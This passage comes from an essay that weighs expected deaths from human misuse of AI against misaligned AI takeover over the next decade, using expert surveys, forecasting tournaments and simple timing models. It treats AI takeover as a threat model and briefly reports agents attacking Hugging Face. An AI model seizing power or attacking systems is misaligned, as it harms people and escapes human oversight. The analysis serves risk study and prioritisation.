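The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks most relevant here.

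| Risk | No new measures | Cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks therefore ranks above misalignment. It was also the risk the experts most often named among their three biggest worries, though only 27% chose it. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the result as one-in-five odds that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions".

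That summary is misleading, because $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe just as a million deaths would. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech published, also includes a worldwide collapse of democracy. Even with new measures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people among these risks. Hardly anyone expects either to kill a million people by 2030, so the experts must often have had other kinds of harm in mind.

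The study therefore ranks events by how likely they are, and a ranking by expected deaths could easily be the reverse. Suppose that only one in 100 of the misalignment catastrophes was a takeover that killed half of humanity, and the rest killed nobody. At a 17% chance of catastrophe, that would mean about 7 million expected deaths. To match it, the weapons and cyberattack catastrophes would have to kill an average of 34 million people, counting those that did only financial damage.

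The gap between 21% and 17% is too small to mean much, even for ranking events. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the two figures come from partly different groups of people. The categories overlap too. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned AI, and Saeri and colleagues note that an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could be counted there or under weapons.

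The Delphi experts' estimates are probably too high as well. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. A different panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. That implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 from all AI risks together. The Delphi experts gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold for deaths was much higher.

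### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years, also answered a question much closer to the one about expected deaths. In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive died within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

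| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' estimates mentioned earlier, 0.1% by 2030 and 0.88% by 2050, are close to what the experts expect if progress is slow. If the risk is spread evenly between 2030 and 2050, the experts' implied probability for the next ten years is about 2.2% with rapid progress and 0.36% with slow progress. So even if progress is rapid and every such catastrophe is a takeover, the median expert's estimate is about a sixteenth of Shlegeris's 35%. If such a catastrophe killed half of humanity, that estimate would amount to 91 million expected deaths.

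The published figures do not separate takeover from misuse. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. These shares cover catastrophes in which AI plays any role. Experts who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. They would presumably include a nuclear war that AI helped to cause, which belongs on the human side of this comparison.

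The panel did rank causes for the much smaller event, defined as 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate human use of AI as a weapon came lower. This ranking is little help in judging what might kill billions, because it includes causes such as train crashes, which could easily kill 50 people but never a tenth of humanity.

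Among catastrophes of that size, takeovers could be rarer than human-driven ones and still account for more expected deaths. Suppose a takeover kills 50% of humanity on average, while human-driven catastrophes above the threshold kill 15%. Takeover then accounts for more expected deaths if it makes up more than 23% of the catastrophes (0.23 × 50 ≈ 0.77 × 15). If the human-driven ones killed 30% on average, takeover's share would have to exceed 37.5%.

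The same survey supports the earlier finding that human power grabs are fairly likely but not very deadly. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That is several times the probability the experts gave for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. But a country can also become authoritarian without anyone using AI to seize control of it.

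The experts' figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year both before 2030 and for the two decades after. This is odd, because in the rapid scenario AI becomes as capable as the best humans only around 2030, so the annual risk of takeover ought to rise sharply after that. The experts may have been thinking mostly of dangers that exist already, such as misuse, or they may have chosen round numbers without working out the annual rates. The survey closed on 10 June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so some experts might give higher figures now.

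### How the horizon changes the ranking

People can already use AI to do harm, but an AI can't take over until it is strong enough to have a real chance of succeeding. Until then, misuse accounts for almost all the expected deaths in this comparison, and any others would come from failed takeover attempts by weaker AIs. A forecast for the next two years should therefore rank misuse first, even if the forecaster thinks takeover is very likely by 2036.

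The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows this effect. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, had them debate in teams for several months, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. The superforecasters' median answers below come from a summary by the institute and Hadshar, where extinction includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

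| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over a tenth of humanity | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons 50 times as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, but only about twice as likely to do so by 2100. They considered nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, but considered AI the likelier cause over longer periods, by a factor of three by 2050 and five by 2100.

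The nuclear figures cover every kind of nuclear war, most of which would have nothing to do with AI, so they aren't estimates of misuse. The annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe stays close to 0.06% until 2050, while the annual risk from AI is nearly 30 times as high between 2030 and 2050 as before 2030. The tournament's AI experts also expected the risk from AI to rise after 2030, but their estimates were higher, at 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

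Forecasters in 2022 put most of the danger after 2030 because they expected strong AI to arrive late. AI has since reached the capabilities that have been tested sooner than they predicted, so their estimates for 2050 may be a better guide to the next ten years than their estimates for 2030. In the 2050 estimates, superforecasters still rated nuclear war about 2.5 times as likely as AI to cause mass death.

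A simple model shows how soon takeover could overtake misuse. Suppose that misuse adds *m* expected deaths every year from now on. Takeover adds none for the first *T* years, then *r* a year. After *t* years, the totals are:

misuse = *m* × *t*

takeover = *r* × (*t* − *T*)

If *r* is larger than *m*, the expected deaths from takeover and misuse are equal when *t* = *rT* ÷ (*r* − *m*). Otherwise, expected deaths from takeover never catch up with those from misuse.

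The illustrative ten-year totals given earlier for misuse were 50 million expected deaths from biological attacks with weak defences, 20 million from war and 16 million from human power grabs. They add up to 86 million, or 8.6 million a year, though this may count some wars of conquest twice. The table shows when total expected deaths from takeover would pass those from misuse, assuming a takeover kills half of humanity at once.

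| Chance of takeover within ten years | Takeover possible after three years | Takeover possible after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.1 years | 7.1 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 3% | 5.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 1% | Not within the decade | Not within the decade |

If Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover is right, expected deaths from takeover exceed those from misuse within about two months of takeover becoming possible, so the ranking depends almost entirely on when AI becomes strong enough. At 3%, the ranking is also sensitive to how many of the deaths occur within the decade. If only the deaths from the seizure of power did, takeover would account for 62 million expected deaths, and misuse would stay ahead throughout.

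The model also helps explain the Delphi result. The experts considered the five years to September 2030. Greenblatt expects the situation to become very dangerous in about 2029, so even someone who shares his views would expect only a year or so of serious takeover risk in that period, but five years of misuse.

### A forecast with most of the risk early

If most of the danger comes before AI is strong enough to take over, misuse could remain the larger source of deaths over the whole decade. One forecast of early danger comes from Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early-warning system for engineered pandemics. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he put about a 10% chance on things going so badly by 2028 that neither he nor his readers would be around for a follow-up.

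A commenter thought this was far too high and asked him how the risk was spread over time. The table shows what share of the risk of dying in an AI-caused catastrophe by mid-2040 each of them placed before earlier dates.

| By the middle of | Kaufman | The commenter |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 1% |
| 2030 | 80% | 5% |
| 2032 | 90% | 20% |
| 2035 | 95% | 60% |

Kaufman put the total risk at 25%, which gives about 10% by 2028, 20% by 2030 and 24% by 2035. He reasoned that AI is moving very quickly and that much of the danger lies in futures where people have no time to build defences. The commenter was unsure whether the total should be nearer 10% or 70%, but either way put the chance of catastrophe by 2028 below 1%.

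The commenter also asked whether Kaufman mainly meant an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic or something else. Kaufman replied that biological risk was a large part of the early danger, and that drones, toxins and a collapse of society that left people without food were also significant. He did not say who would release a pathogen, but he probably meant mostly people, because the question had contrasted pandemics with takeover and he describes his own work in the post as urgent because AI can increasingly replace the advice of expert virologists. His answer doesn't rule out an AI releasing one for its own ends.

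If people did cause all of the early risk, Kaufman's forecast would come close to reversing the ranking over ten years. Human attackers would account for 10 of the 24 percentage points of risk up to 2035, and would need only two of the remaining 14 to match takeover, assuming each kind of catastrophe killed about the same number of people.

This is a good reason not to assume that anyone very worried about AI must rank takeover first, but the 10% is hard to accept. It implies about a 5% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, while the biosecurity specialists surveyed in 2025 gave only 1.5% a year to any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, even if AI could match top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Mirror organisms are among the likelier ways for biology to kill almost everyone, because they would be built from mirror-image molecules that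 immune systems might not recognise. But in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman said that the risk from mirror biology is mostly more than two years away because it is very hard to do. He also warned readers not to put much weight on his numbers.

### Where the next dollar should go

The largest source of expected deaths isn't necessarily the best place to spend more money. The number of deaths an extra dollar prevents depends on the size of the risk and on how much that dollar reduces it. Suppose that $10 million would cut the takeover risk by only 0.01%, because many people already work on it and the remaining problems are difficult. That would prevent 145,000 of 1.45 billion expected deaths. If the same money cut the risk of human power grabs by 1%, it would prevent 160,000 deaths, even though the illustrative total for power grabs is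 only 16 million.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. When asked in the survey at the end of the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, they gave the most to nuclear weapons and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded, given what others were already spending.

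Most of the 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted more work on preventing AI-enabled human takeover. As a group, they slightly preferred less work on misaligned takeover, but that preference came almost entirely from people who expected AI able to do more than 90% of jobs to arrive after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment. The time horizon matters here too, because people who expect strong AI later have less reason to put misaligned takeover first today.

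Critics doubt that the survey represents the field. One commenter argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and that widely read memos at the event had presented human takeover as a priority risk before the poll. The commenter guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another listed groups with different views, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An organiser replied that attendees themselves had voted the memos up, and that many had probably answered the poll before reading them.

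The question was also ambiguous about whether the total budget could grow. Respondents who thought it could might ask for more of everything, while those who took it as fixed would have to cut something, and misaligned takeover was an obvious candidate because it already receives a great deal of attention. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what one influential group considers neglected, but poor evidence of what it expects to kill the most people.

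### Whether the forecasts are reliable enough to rank

Probabilities like these may be too unreliable to rank anything. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks trying to narrow the disagreement between two groups of 11 people. The concerned group, all specialists, began with a median 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, began at 0.1%. After the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. One of the best questions they found that would have an answer by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

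A gap of more than 160-fold is much larger than most of the margins in this comparison. For example, with 86 million expected deaths from misuse, misuse would come out ahead if Shlegeris's figure were 17 times too high.

Trusting the better forecasters doesn't settle the matter either. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the 38 of 172 questions from 2022 that had answers so far. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI made on four tests, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall, because both also got other subjects wrong, such as the cost of green hydrogen. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to their estimates of the long-term risks. Individual forecasters also did no better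 than assuming nothing would change.

One commenter on the 2023 project went further, arguing that if an argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably a bad one. This is less convincing because the same kind of people were so surprised by AI's progress. Another commenter pointed out that predicting a break with history always takes a longer argument than predicting that things will go on as before.

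The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A ten-year comparison depends mostly on timing, so the groups' similar thousand-year estimates don't help much in making it.

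The best reply to the objection is that expected deaths already account for uncertainty about whom to believe. If someone gives Shlegeris's 35% a one-in-ten chance of being right and otherwise accepts 0.1%, the average is about 3.6%, or 149 million expected deaths, which still exceeds the 86 million from misuse. Doubting a high estimate reduces its effect on the average, but when the possible death toll is in the billions, the effect stays large unless the doubt is very strong.

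The same reasoning also raises the estimate for misuse. Kaufman's 10% by 2028 would mean 830 million expected deaths if people caused all of it and nearly everyone died. If that forecast is also given a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the estimate stays at 86 million otherwise, the misuse total is about 160 million, slightly more than the total for takeover. One could fairly give Kaufman's figure less weight than Shlegeris's, since Greenblatt independently defends a similar takeover estimate at length and Kaufman tells readers not to rely on his own. At a one-in-twenty chance, the misuse total falls to about 123 million, which is below the total for takeover.
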